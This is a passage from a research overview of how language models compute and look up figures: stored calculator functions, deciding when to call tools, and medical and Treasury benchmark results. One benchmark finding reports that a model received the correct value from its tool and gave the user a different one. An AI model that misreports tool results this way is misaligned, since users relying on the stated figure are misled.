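Correct code can also apply an outdated formula. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared the 55 calculators with current guidelines and flagged 16. Four of these had a newer replacement, including MELD-Na, which the United States used to rank patients waiting for a liver until MELD 3.0 replaced it in July 2023. The benchmark still counts the old version as correct. Like a population figure, a formula needs a date and a source, and a chatbot that reports a score should give the version it used.

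In other cases, there is no consensus on which version of a formula is right. The weight in the Cockcroft-Gault formula, for example, could be the patient's actual weight, an ideal weight for their height, or something in between. In one of the benchmark's cases, a program that used a woman's ideal weight returned 40.96 mL/min, which was marked correct. Another program used her actual weight of 61 kg and returned 46.81, which was marked wrong. A doctor might defend either. A fixed function makes results comparable by applying the same choice to everyone, though that choice isn't necessarily correct.

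### Generating the functions in advance

Writing and testing functions by hand is slow, so some researchers have a strong model write them once, test them, and store them. *AgentMD* describes a system that built 2,164 calculators this way from medical papers. More than 85% passed quality checks, so about 300 could still be faulty. The system answered 87.7% of risk questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone.

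The system that Zhong and colleagues built in October 2026 divides the work between a large model and a small one. For each of the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench, it proceeds as follows:

1. Software searches medical reference sites for the calculator, and a model turns the result into a specification that lists every input with its permitted units and categories.
2. GPT-5.5 writes a Python function from the specification.
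3. Software runs the function on eight past cases with known answers and returns any failures to GPT-5.5, which can revise the code up to four times.
4. Software stores the finished function.

From then on, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which the researchers fine-tuned for the task, reads each patient's note and fills in the inputs, and the stored function computes the answer. Building all 55 functions took 147 calls to GPT-5.5. Each case then took about 2.6 seconds on two consumer graphics cards, so a hospital could keep patient notes on its own machines.

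The system answered 86.73% of the 1,100 cases correctly. The same small model, fine-tuned to give the answer directly, got 69.46%, so handing the formula and arithmetic to functions raised accuracy by about 17 points. The gain depended on the quality of the functions. When GPT-5.5 wrote them from memory, with no search and no repairs, they gave correct results for only 74.45% of cases even with perfect inputs, compared with 94.91% for the finished set. Zhong and colleagues cite a result of 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, writing a new Python program for every case. The half-point difference is not meaningful, and the advantage of the stored functions is that they cost less and people can inspect them.

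Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 came from misread inputs and 66 from the functions. In one misreading, the note listed atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but did not name the condition. The small model recorded no high cholesterol, so the patient's heart score came out as 4 instead of 5. One faulty function, which converted steroid doses, searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of the benchmark's 6.03 mg. Eight test cases were too few to expose the error, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may not cover every branch. A person reading the code could fix the bug in a minute, and the fix would apply to every later patient.

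The small model got 97.47% of individual inputs right, and the calculators need about six inputs each on average. Misread inputs made 7.3% of the answers wrong. If errors were independent, about 14% of cases would contain at least one misread input. The share of wrong answers was lower partly because errors cluster in difficult notes and partly because some don't change the result. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, accuracy still fell as the number of inputs rose, from 68.9% for calculators with up to three inputs to 54.0% for four to seven and 42.8% for more than seven.

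Zhong and colleagues tested their system only on new patients for the same 55 calculators, so it is unknown how well the system would build a function for a rule without eight solved examples.

### Arithmetic with a proof

Outside software can do exact calculations for a model. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026), of the MIT Media Lab, reports a small network that does addition itself, with sums that are provably correct at any length.

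The network is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that can read images, with some extra training. It works on a picture of a sheet of squared paper. At each step it sees only three squares and writes a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary software then moves the view to the next column. For addition, each of the two digit squares can hold one of ten digits or a blank, and there may or may not be a carry, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible views. All the operations together, including multiplication and division, have 2,446 possible views.

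A model that makes occasional mistakes gets long sums wrong more often than short ones, however rare its mistakes are. But if the network gets all 2,446 views right, it never makes a mistake, and a thousand-digit sum is as safe as a two-digit one. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then checked all the views in three and a half minutes on the laptop that runs the model. He also proved that no finite set of tests can give the same assurance when each step can read the earlier ones, which is how a dialogue model normally works through a sum.

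The check has to run on the actual device, because compressing a preliminary version to save memory made some correct answers wrong. In the final version, the right answer always outscores the runner-up by more than small differences between machines could cancel out.

On 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20-digit numbers, the small network got every answer right. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. Their errors were all in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits and looked just like correct answers. Language models have become much better at unaided arithmetic since the tests by Bie and colleagues.

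An ordinary calculator program is also exact, and far faster than the sheet, which took a median of 2 seconds for sums of up to 20 digits and 7 seconds for a division. The proof therefore adds little over a calculator for correcting a chatbot's answers. The proof also doesn't cover the model's other steps. Mohsenvand trained a version that holds a conversation and calls the sheet when it needs a number, and on word problems this version set up the wrong calculation about 7% of the time.

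## Choosing between memory, lookup and calculation

Database lookups and calculation rules correct only the figures they are applied to. The model can write a figure from parametric memory, software can look it up, or a rule can compute it. A developer can choose the method for each figure in advance, or the model can choose it while answering.

### A procedure for one figure

1. Separate any judgement from the figures behind it. Software can supply the figures, but no lookup or rule returns the judgement.
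2. Check whether a trusted source publishes the figure itself, for the right place and period and under the right definition. If it does, look the figure up.
3. Otherwise, check whether a known rule produces the figure from values the source does publish. If it does, look up those values and run the rule.
4. If neither works, tell the user that there is no sourced figure. The model can still offer a remembered one, labelled as such.

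Here is the procedure applied to the invented country with 51.2 million people and 98,000 square kilometres:

| Question | What it needs |
|---|---|
| What was the population in 2025? | One lookup |
| What is the population density? | A lookup if the census office publishes it, otherwise two lookups and a division |
| How much has the population grown since the old census? | Two lookups, a subtraction and perhaps a division |
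| Which of its neighbours is the most crowded? | Lookups for every neighbour, a division for each and a sort |
| Is it overcrowded? | A judgement, which the density can inform |

A plain lookup is enough for the first question because the value is stored, settled and unambiguous. If the office has revised the count or defines population in several ways, the query must also specify the edition or the definition.

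Step 2 comes before step 3 because the publisher of a derived figure has already chosen the inputs and the formula. Suppose lakes cover 6,000 of the country's 98,000 square kilometres. The census office divides by land area and publishes a density of 556.5, while dividing by total area gives 522.4. Both are correct, but a user comparing the country with others whose figures use land area needs 556.5. Published figures can also be out of date. If the office last published a density after the old census and used total area, a lookup returns 479.6, and it is better to divide the new population by the area.

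A developer also has to decide when the model's memory is good enough, because following the procedure strictly would require unnecessary database lookups, even for the number of days in a week.

### What a call is worth

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, treat this as a question about gains and costs. They score a model on each question twice, once without a tool and once when it must use one:

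gain = score with the tool − score without it

If the model already answers perfectly, the gain from calling a tool can't be above zero. If the tool returns something misleading, the gain is negative. If the budget covers only K calls, it is best to make them for the K questions with the largest gains. This comparison is made for each question, whereas the override rule for Data Commons compared average accuracy over many figures.

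The researchers tested seven models on 500 requests to describe people, places and other things taken from real chat logs. The tool was web search. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for four of the models, with the share of questions on which the model searched in brackets:

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
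| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Llama searched on every question and Mistral on none, so neither chose when to search. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but its score didn't rise, which suggests that it often searched on the wrong questions. Forcing it to search every time added 0.01 to its score, while choosing perfectly when to search would have added 0.09. When a model has a better memory, more of the benefit comes from searching on the right questions.

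Luck accounts for part of the last column, because taking the better of two attempts raises a score even when the tool makes no difference. The harm from unnecessary searches is easier to see in GPT-OSS-120B's results. Searching improved 44% of its answers to the 350 questions it had answered poorly or partly without search, but worsened 32% of its answers to the 150 it had answered well. Web search returns up to five snippets, which can mislead a model in ways that a single database value would not if the query is right.

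### Who decides

A fixed rule outside the model can send every question about a public statistic to the database and every request for a listed formula to its function. Developers can read and test such a rule, and it handles the same question the same way each time. But it works only on questions it can detect. A rule that searches for the word "density" will miss "How many people live on each square kilometre?"

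A model handles unusual wording better, but it may call tools for no reason. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model that, at one stage of its training, called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none, including a Wikipedia search for "hi". The developers found an internal signal that separated messages needing a tool from the rest almost perfectly, and used it to steer the model. But the preview version already had hand-written tool rules. With those in place, steering raised the number of usable replies only from 91 to 93 out of 159, so the developers left it out.

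Larger models also commonly call tools too readily. A second paper titled *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that six models did well when a call was needed and much worse when none was. In one example, a user asked for something on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model called the tool instead of asking for those details. The Michigan chatbot sometimes did the same, assuming a value for a missing medical input.

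Missed calls have a different cause. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained only on text has never used a calculator, so it may give the call a low probability even when the arithmetic is hard. Their training method copies one of the model's attempts, forces a calculator call at a point where the word "calculate" was already likely, and lets the model finish. If all the ordinary attempts at a problem fail, the model learns from how much better or worse the forced version did.

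### Can models tell when they need a calculator?

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (May 2026), using tasks graded by difficulty. Some tasks are calculations, some ask for facts, and some require following a procedure, such as tracing a computer program. The easy calculations are sums like 20 + 20, a medium one is (810 × 87) − 85 + 178, and a hard one multiplies an 11-digit number by a 12-digit number. The hard factual questions ask about invented events, so no model could have learned the answers.

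The study tested six open models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3. Without tools, they averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. A model that uses tools well would therefore answer most easy tasks directly and call a tool for nearly every hard one.

With tools available and no instructions about using them, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, about two for each. The researchers then tried different instructions. The table gives the average change for the six models compared with no instruction:

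| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −1.0 | −0.06 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −8.4 | −0.46 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −28.7 | −0.71 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | −1.7 | −0.48 |

The first instruction changed almost nothing. The second instruction reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks, and accuracy fell most on the hard ones. For the Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, calls fell from 2,118 to 484 and accuracy dropped by 18.5 points, so the model lost one correct answer for every four calls it avoided.

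Telling models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some but hurt others. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid request.

The last row of the table comes from probes, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden state as input. The hidden state is the numbers the model has computed after reading the question and before writing anything. The researchers labelled each of 900 training tasks by whether the model failed it without tools, and trained the probes to predict that label. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on new tasks.

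So the hidden state carried good information about whether a tool was needed, but that information had little effect on the model's behaviour. To use it, the researchers started each reply with a short sentence, chosen using the probe, that said the model would either answer directly or call a tool, and let the model continue. Tool calls fell by 38% on average. For the 4-billion-weight Qwen3, the method avoided about 50 calls for each correct answer lost.

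The word "know" in the paper's title implies more than this. A probe could learn to react to the length of a number, and Sun and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out such surface cues. However, the AUROC was at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so the probe did more than tell easy tasks from hard ones. A probe trained only to separate those two levels also did somewhat worse on one model, though it had fewer training examples.

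The method didn't suit every model. Llama 3.1 8B made fewer calls but lost 9.8 points of accuracy. The method also requires access to the hidden state, which commercial APIs don't provide. Developers using an API can instead ask the model whether it can manage without a tool and use the probability it gives to "No". On the 4-billion-weight Qwen3, this gave 87.1% accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task, compared with 90.4% accuracy for the probe. All six models are well behind the current best, so newer models may need fewer calls.

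Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers on hidden states, and these predicted whether a model needed help more accurately than the model's own statements did. The classifiers could not reliably predict whether the tool would help. Whether a model needs help depends on the model and the question, but whether the tool helps also depends on what it returns, and a database may not contain the figure.

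### When the tool is there and the answer is still wrong

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a May 2026 comparison of 61 models on medical tasks, gave some of the models a calculator and a restricted version of Python for the medical calculations in MedCalc-Bench. A few improved a great deal, including MiniMax M2 and Olmo 3 7B. Others barely changed, and some got much worse. The researchers sorted the regressions, the questions that a model had got right without tools and got wrong with them. Here are some of the models:

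| Model | Regressions | Made no call | Called, wrong answer | Answer in unreadable format | Changed a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44 | 2.3% | 52.3% | 0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 44.4% | 35.2% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 82 | 46.3% | 37.8% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| GLM 4.7 | 219 | 23.7% | 24.7% | 46.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 270 | 7.0% | 67.8% | 3.3% | 0% |
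| Granite 4.0H Small | 295 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 13 cases, Gemini 3 Pro Preview received the correct value from its tool but gave the user a different one. This is worse than a copying error because the model replaced the result instead of trying to repeat it. Warner and colleagues suggest that strong models are overconfident in their ability to answer without tools. Another explanation they offer for GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS is that the older interface used for the test may have dropped the models' reasoning between calls.

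The regression counts exaggerate the harm, because a model's answers vary from run to run. GPT-OSS-120B had 82 regressions while its overall score barely changed, so about as many wrong answers must have become right. When a model made no call, the tool could have affected its answer only by being available.

The high share of wrong answers after a tool call is easier to explain. Krohn-Grimberghe audited the same benchmark and found that most of the difficulty lies in recalling the formula. A calculator and Python don't supply the formula, so a model that recalls the wrong one will get the wrong answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

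A tool can make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't use it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) used questions that six models answered correctly 98.2% of the time without a tool. When an unnecessary tool was added, the strongest Gemini model in the test lost about a third of its correct answers, while an open model with 20 billion weights lost almost none. Llama called the tool in 76% of trials and answered only 38% correctly, while Grok called it in 16% of trials and still answered every question correctly. The number of calls therefore doesn't explain the losses, and a developer can't predict them from a model's size or general ability.

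A model is sometimes right to reject a tool's result, since the tool may have returned the wrong row. *MemToC* (2026), which tests models with false tool results that conflict with their memory, shows how hard it is to measure how often models follow or reject tools. In a pilot run, a Llama model's measured rate of following wrong values was 0.47 when software first extracted the answer from the reply, but 0.06 when software only counted overlapping words, because the model's answers were long. Published rates of following or ignoring tools are therefore hard to interpret without the scoring method.

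### Reasoning errors that come with code

A correct calculation can also weaken the reasoning around it. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) collects 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. For example, when a problem requires the smallest value of an expression, a program can try many inputs and find a likely minimum, but a solution must also show that no smaller value exists.

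In November 2025 the researchers reported results for seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without Python. To compare reasoning, they took problems with correct final answers and had GPT-5 judge which solution contained fewer errors, with the order shuffled. Results for four of the models, and the average for all seven, were:

| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code | Judge preferred the solution without code |
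|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| Average of seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

With code, the models made fewer arithmetic and algebra mistakes but more logical errors and unsupported assumptions. They often presented a numerical search as if it settled the question. The researchers call this tool-induced myopia. They read 10 of the most suspicious solutions from each model by hand and found it in 54.3%.

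The average preference of 52.4% is close to an even split, and for Claude Opus 4 the judge clearly preferred the solutions with code. The two models that gained most in accuracy were also the two whose reasoning didn't suffer on this measure. The gap grew with the number of tool calls, but models probably make more calls on harder problems, so the calls may not be the cause.

Adding a sentence that told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning. The judge then preferred its solutions to those of the ordinary version with code in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on pairs of better and worse solutions raised the preference to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%.

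Dividing a population by an area takes little reasoning, so using a calculator for it can do little harm. The risk is greater when the question is whether a place is overcrowded, because a model with a calculator could compare the density with some threshold and present the result as if it settled the question. Step 1 of the procedure guards against this by separating the judgement about overcrowding from the density figure.

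### Forcing a call or leaving the choice

A tool's running time is rarely a reason to avoid it. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), code ran in under a second, and most of the delay came from the model's own writing. Token use rose by at most about 35%, for a 4-billion-weight model that needed several calls. A 30-billion-weight model often used fewer tokens with code because the program replaced long written working. Paid web searches and long tool descriptions cost more, and the Michigan chatbot cost more than twice as much per message as the model alone.

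Forcing a model to call a tool has mixed effects on accuracy. On Sun and colleagues' chains of three linked tasks, mandatory tool use raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 62.4% to 77.8% but lowered the 4-billion-weight Qwen3's from 82.1% to 76.1%. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that when questions contained distracting material, models reasoning step by step without tools did better than the same models using them. The loss from using tools was larger in multi-step calculations, where a mistake in making the call can spoil every later step, than in finding facts.

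When an answer includes a figure, an unnecessary lookup in a local database wastes a moment, while a missed one leaves the user with an unsourced number that looks like all the others. It is therefore reasonable to force the model to call a tool for figures that a tested query or function covers. Where coverage is poor, forcing a call can produce a wrong answer instead of none, as happened in the federal data pilot, so software should allow an empty result for those questions. It can also withhold the tools from messages that ask for no figure.

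A developer can test the choice by running a sample of real questions with the tool forced, optional and absent, and counting both kinds of mistake. The test needs more than one wording of the instructions. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that wording affects comparisons between models with and without tools more than comparisons among models without tools.

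## Questions that need both a lookup and a calculation

A population density takes two lookups and a division, and the answer is right only if every step succeeds. Suppose a system finds the right record 90% of the time, reads the right value from it 95% of the time, picks the right formula 95% of the time and does the arithmetic correctly 80% of the time. The percentages are invented, but the same formula works for any others:

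P(right answer) = P(record) × P(value) × P(formula) × P(arithmetic) = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.65

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds when the earlier ones have. No step fails more than one time in five, yet more than a third of the answers are wrong. The table shows what happens if a developer makes one step perfect:

| Step made perfect | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
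| Reading the value | 68% |
| Choosing the formula | 68% |
| Finding the record | 72% |
| Arithmetic | 81% |

Making one step perfect divides the overall chance of a correct answer by that step's success rate, so fixing the weakest step helps most. Here the weakest step is arithmetic, and a calculator fixes it completely. The overall chance is then 81%, and raising it further requires improving the other steps. The weakest of these is finding the record.

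A correct answer is less likely when a question needs several figures. Calculating density requires a population and an area, so even with perfect arithmetic the chance of a correct answer falls to (0.90 × 0.95)² × 0.95, or 69%. Ranking five neighbouring countries by density requires ten figures, and the chance of getting all ten and the formula right is about 20%. A real system would probably do better, because real errors cluster and a small mistake in one figure may not change the ranking.

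Correct arithmetic also can't fix a figure that uses the wrong definition. Suppose the invented country of 51.2 million people has a total area of 98,000 square kilometres and a land area of 96,000. If a model needs the total area but looks up the land area, it gets a density of 533.3 people per square kilometre instead of 522.4, which is 2.1% too high. A test that accepts anything within 5%, as MedCalc-Bench does for formulas, would mark this answer correct.

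### Patient records and medical calculators

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) tested all of these steps together on 23 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each of its 118 tasks is a doctor's request in everyday language that doesn't name the calculators. In one, the doctor describes an intensive care patient with pneumonia and falling oxygen levels, and asks how bad the problem is and what to do about the ventilator. The reference answer uses ten calculators.

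The patient's details are in a nine-table database built from the records of more than 49,000 real patients. The researchers added an invented patient for each task. The model can query the database, search the web for a calculator's definition and run Python. It has no ready-made calculator functions, so it must find or recall each formula.

Zhu and colleagues scored the model on the share of required calculators it chose, the share of required patient data it fetched, and the share of required calculators for which it gave the right result.

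| Model | Calculators chosen | Data fetched | Results right | Python runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 53.9% | 27.8% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% | 0.06 |
| GLM-4.7 | 51.9% | 50.1% | 15.6% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 19.3% | 1.0% | 3.4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 23 models, but two thirds of its results were still wrong or missing. It chose two thirds of the needed calculators and got the right result from about half of those. Missing data could explain most of the errors in the other half. If a calculator needs two inputs and the model fetches each one 71% of the time, it has both only about 50% of the time. This is a rough check, because one query often returns several inputs at once and many calculators need more than two.

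The models often avoided tools, as in other tests, but running Python more often was not associated with better results. GPT-5 almost never ran it and got nearly as many results right as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.1 70B ran it more than three times per task but got 1% right, because it rarely had the right calculator or data to put into a program.

In the pneumonia case, GPT-5 got two of the ten results right and omitted four calculators. For another, it worked on the amount of air per breath instead of the required depth of the breathing tube. For the remaining three, it chose the right calculator but gave no correct result. One of these was the patient's oxygen saturation divided by the oxygen setting, 91 ÷ 0.80 = 113.8. Both numbers were in the database, but the model reported that it could not find the saturation. It also reported that the ventilator settings were missing, because the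 database kept them in free-text notes instead of their own columns.

Zhu and colleagues attribute 52.5% of errors to omitted calculators and 47.2% to wrong results and wrong choices. They don't state how many tasks these percentages cover, but the percentages can't come from the eight failures in the pneumonia case. They describe arithmetic errors as rare for GPT-5 and frequent for small models. Scores were lower for neurology and psychiatry than for intensive care, probably because neurology and psychiatry rely more on long scoring scales than on short formulas.

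### Training a model to use every tool

The researchers then trained two small Qwen3 models, which they call CalcMate, on about 1,000 example tasks. In each example, the model plans the whole task, searches for the calculator's definition, checks which fields the database has, queries it and computes the result in Python.

| Model | Calculators chosen | Data fetched | Results right |
|---|---|---|---|
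| Qwen3 4B | 20.0% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| CalcMate 4B | 57.0% | 71.1% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9% | 23.9% | 6.0% |
| CalcMate 30B | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% |

The larger CalcMate chose as many of the right calculators as Claude Opus 4.5 and fetched slightly more of the data, but it got only 20.1% of results right, compared with 33.9% for Opus. Most of the difference must therefore arise after those two steps. Arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because CalcMate ran Python about eight times per task. It probably wrote the wrong rule into the program or entered a value in the wrong place. That would agree with Krohn-Grimberghe's audit of MedCalc-Bench, in which missing formulas reduced accuracy more than arithmetic errors did.

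The scores depend on a fixed list of expected calculators. GPT-5 drafted the workflows, and the researchers reviewed them and checked the answers against medical websites. Doctors could still reasonably choose other calculators. GPT-5 used an average of 3.3 unlisted calculators per task, and the test gives no credit for these, even if a doctor would find some of them useful.

### Official figures in scanned documents

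Unlike these patient records, many official figures exist only as images of printed pages, which a program has to convert into text before anyone can query them. This conversion is called parsing, and for tables it includes working out which row and column each number belongs to.

In *OfficeQA Pro*, Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (March 2026) tested agents on 133 questions about an archive of 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins. The bulletins go back to 1939, and the issues before 1996 are scans. One question requires fitting a straight line to income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942, and about 62% of the questions need more than basic arithmetic. An answer counts only if it matches exactly. The researchers work for Databricks, a data company that also makes the parsing software used in the test.

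From memory alone, every model answered under 3% of the questions correctly. If answers within 5% of the true value count as correct, scores rise to 17–24%, so the models often remembered roughly how large the answer was. In one case, a model used another agency's figures and a different definition of debt, but its ratio was only about 0.5% off.

The researchers then ran agents that could search files and run code. They varied two things: whether the agent had the whole archive or only the pages it needed, and whether the pages were original files or parsed text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

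| Agent's model | Whole archive, original | Whole archive, parsed | Right pages, original | Right pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Average | 34.1 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 59.7 |

Parsing the whole archive raised the average score by 12.5 points, with the largest gain, 20.3 points, for GPT-5.4. The paper's headline relative gain of 16.1% matches the results for agents that already had the right pages. Agents that had to search the whole archive had a larger relative gain, about 44%, and their situation is closer to that of an organisation with a large archive.

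We can also test the multiplication rule with these four columns. Accuracy in the best column is 59.7%. Having to search the archive multiplies it by 0.78 (46.6 ÷ 59.7), and having to read the original pages multiplies it by 0.87. If the two difficulties were independent, agents facing both would score 0.78 × 0.87 × 59.7, or about 40%, but they scored 34.1%. An agent that can't read a page properly also can't recognize it as the one it needs, so poor reading makes searching worse.

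Even with the right pages and clean text, the agents got about 40% of the questions wrong. Most of these errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, such as a sample variance in place of a population variance. Others came from reading a value from the wrong row or column. The error rate would be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers had removed 113 easier questions that two strong agents both answered correctly.

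People found the task difficult too. Three annotators who had helped write questions tried 30 from the full set, including easier ones. Even when given the right pages, they averaged 51.1%, compared with 71.1% for the agents. Their most common mistake was using a similar but wrong figure, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing debt. They also gave some answers in the wrong units.

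The choice of parser also mattered. The same agent and three models averaged 50.4% with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with a commercial rival. Databricks ran this comparison of its own product, so a buyer should repeat it on their own documents.

Newer models still struggle with these questions. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a successor benchmark with 90 questions on another Treasury archive, covering 1793 to 2024. Four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% in their makers' own agent software and 52.8% in Genie, a Databricks agent that works from parsed text. Parsing may not explain all of the 15-point gain, because Genie differs in other ways too. In its maker's software, Claude Fable 5 often got stuck trying to parse many documents and cost an average of $37.36 per question. In Genie it cost about a ninth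 as much and scored 14.4 points higher.

### One misread digit

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same archive as the Databricks successor but gives agents no parsed text. An agent has to search 1,435 scanned files by name in a copy of the file-storage service Dropbox, send the pages it chooses to the commercial reading service Reducto, and reply with one number within 30 minutes. Ten agents each tried all 70 questions three times.

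Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 51.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest rate, 16.7%. The gap between the top two is small enough to be chance. When Argon gave a number, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 69% for Opus, but it ran out of time in more than a quarter of its attempts.

Misread digits caused 36% of all failures, more than any other cause. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. In one task, the correct balance of the unemployment accounts in 1945 is $6,679,298,407.45, but one 8 is so faint that it looks like a 6. Sixteen of the 30 attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45, and 11 were correct. The wrong answer is off by only 0.00003%, so no check for plausible size would catch it. Subtracting total withdrawals from total receipts, both listed on the same page, gives the correct figure.

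The document can also be wrong. To find how much spending on Census Bureau salaries rose from 1979 to 1980, an agent needs a subtotal that the Treasury printed as $50,521,194.74, but the rows above it add up to $50,531,194.75. The correct rise is 9.11%, and eight attempts gave 9.13%, the result of using the printed subtotal. The test has seven tasks with such misprints, and agents succeeded in 24% of their attempts on them, compared with 41% on the others. In 30 failed replies, the agent's check had pointed to the right figure, but the agent reported the printed one.

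Scores also varied with the type of question:

| What the question asks for | Tasks | Share with very blurry scans | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two items in one year | 12 | 42% | 25.6% |
| Sum of lines in one table | 10 | 40% | 36.3% |
| One printed figure | 7 | 43% | 37.1% |
| Change between two periods | 12 | 33% | 40.3% |
| A statistic or selection over many years | 11 | 0% | 42.4% |
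| Share of a total | 13 | 23% | 44.1% |
| Percentage change or excess | 5 | 20% | 63.3% |

Agents did worse on questions that ask for one printed figure, which need no calculation, than on questions about statistics covering many years. The statistics questions had no very blurry scans, so for this archive scan quality mattered more than the difficulty of the calculation. The question writers also chose figures that they could confirm from a table's totals, which favours faint, hard-to-read ones.

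Rounding probably explains part of the score gap between questions about differences and questions about percentages. An answer in dollars usually has to be right to within about a dollar, so one misread digit makes it wrong. A percentage rounded to two decimals often stays the same even if a digit in the thousands is wrong. However, the group with the highest score has only five tasks and fewer blurry scans.

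Subtraction can also magnify a small error. One question asks how much the State Department's appropriations for foreign affairs changed between 1923 and 1924. The totals were $8,768,393.16 and $8,741,552.24, a fall of $26,840.92. Seven attempts put the 1923 total $90,000 too low, an error of about 1%, and so reported a rise of $63,159.08.

Turning the scans into text in advance would not necessarily help here. Before the main test, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent tried draft versions of the questions with pre-parsed text and solved 23 of 70 (33%). On 39 others, it gave a wrong answer that the question writers had predicted. In the main test, with the scans and Reducto, the same model solved 41.9% of its attempts, though the comparison is rough because the questions and instructions changed slightly in between. Many of the predicted wrong answers were misread figures, which suggests that the pre-parsed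 text also contained misread digits. A lookup in a database built from such text would return the same wrong digit every time.

### Which step limits accuracy

Arithmetic does not appear to be the main cause of strong models' wrong answers in any of these tests. In MedMCP-Calc, where the data was already in a database, GPT-5 omitted calculators or failed to find values. In the Treasury archives, agents' errors came mostly from finding and reading pages, and then from choosing the formula or table cell. A developer who has already connected a calculator should therefore check its inputs first. However, Zhu and colleagues found frequent arithmetic errors in small models.

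These scores don't establish whether databases are harder than documents. Claude Opus 4.5's 33.9% is an average share of correct results, with credit for each calculator. Claude Opus 5.5's 64.8% is the share of attempts that gave one exact number. The models are also about a year apart, and the designers of the Treasury tests deliberately chose hard questions.

When an attempt fails at one step, it is also unclear whether the later steps would have succeeded. For example, when GPT-5 omitted a calculator, nobody could tell whether it would have applied the formula correctly. Tambi and colleagues assigned each failed attempt a single main cause, so an attempt that misread a digit and would also have used the wrong formula counts only as a misreading. Fixing every misreading would therefore probably raise accuracy by less than their 36% share of the failures suggests.

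The tests also score a model together with the software around it. Every agent in TreasuryQA Bench used the same reading service, and a different service could change the scores and their order. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra ran in the same agent software and finished 35 points apart, so the model also matters a great deal.

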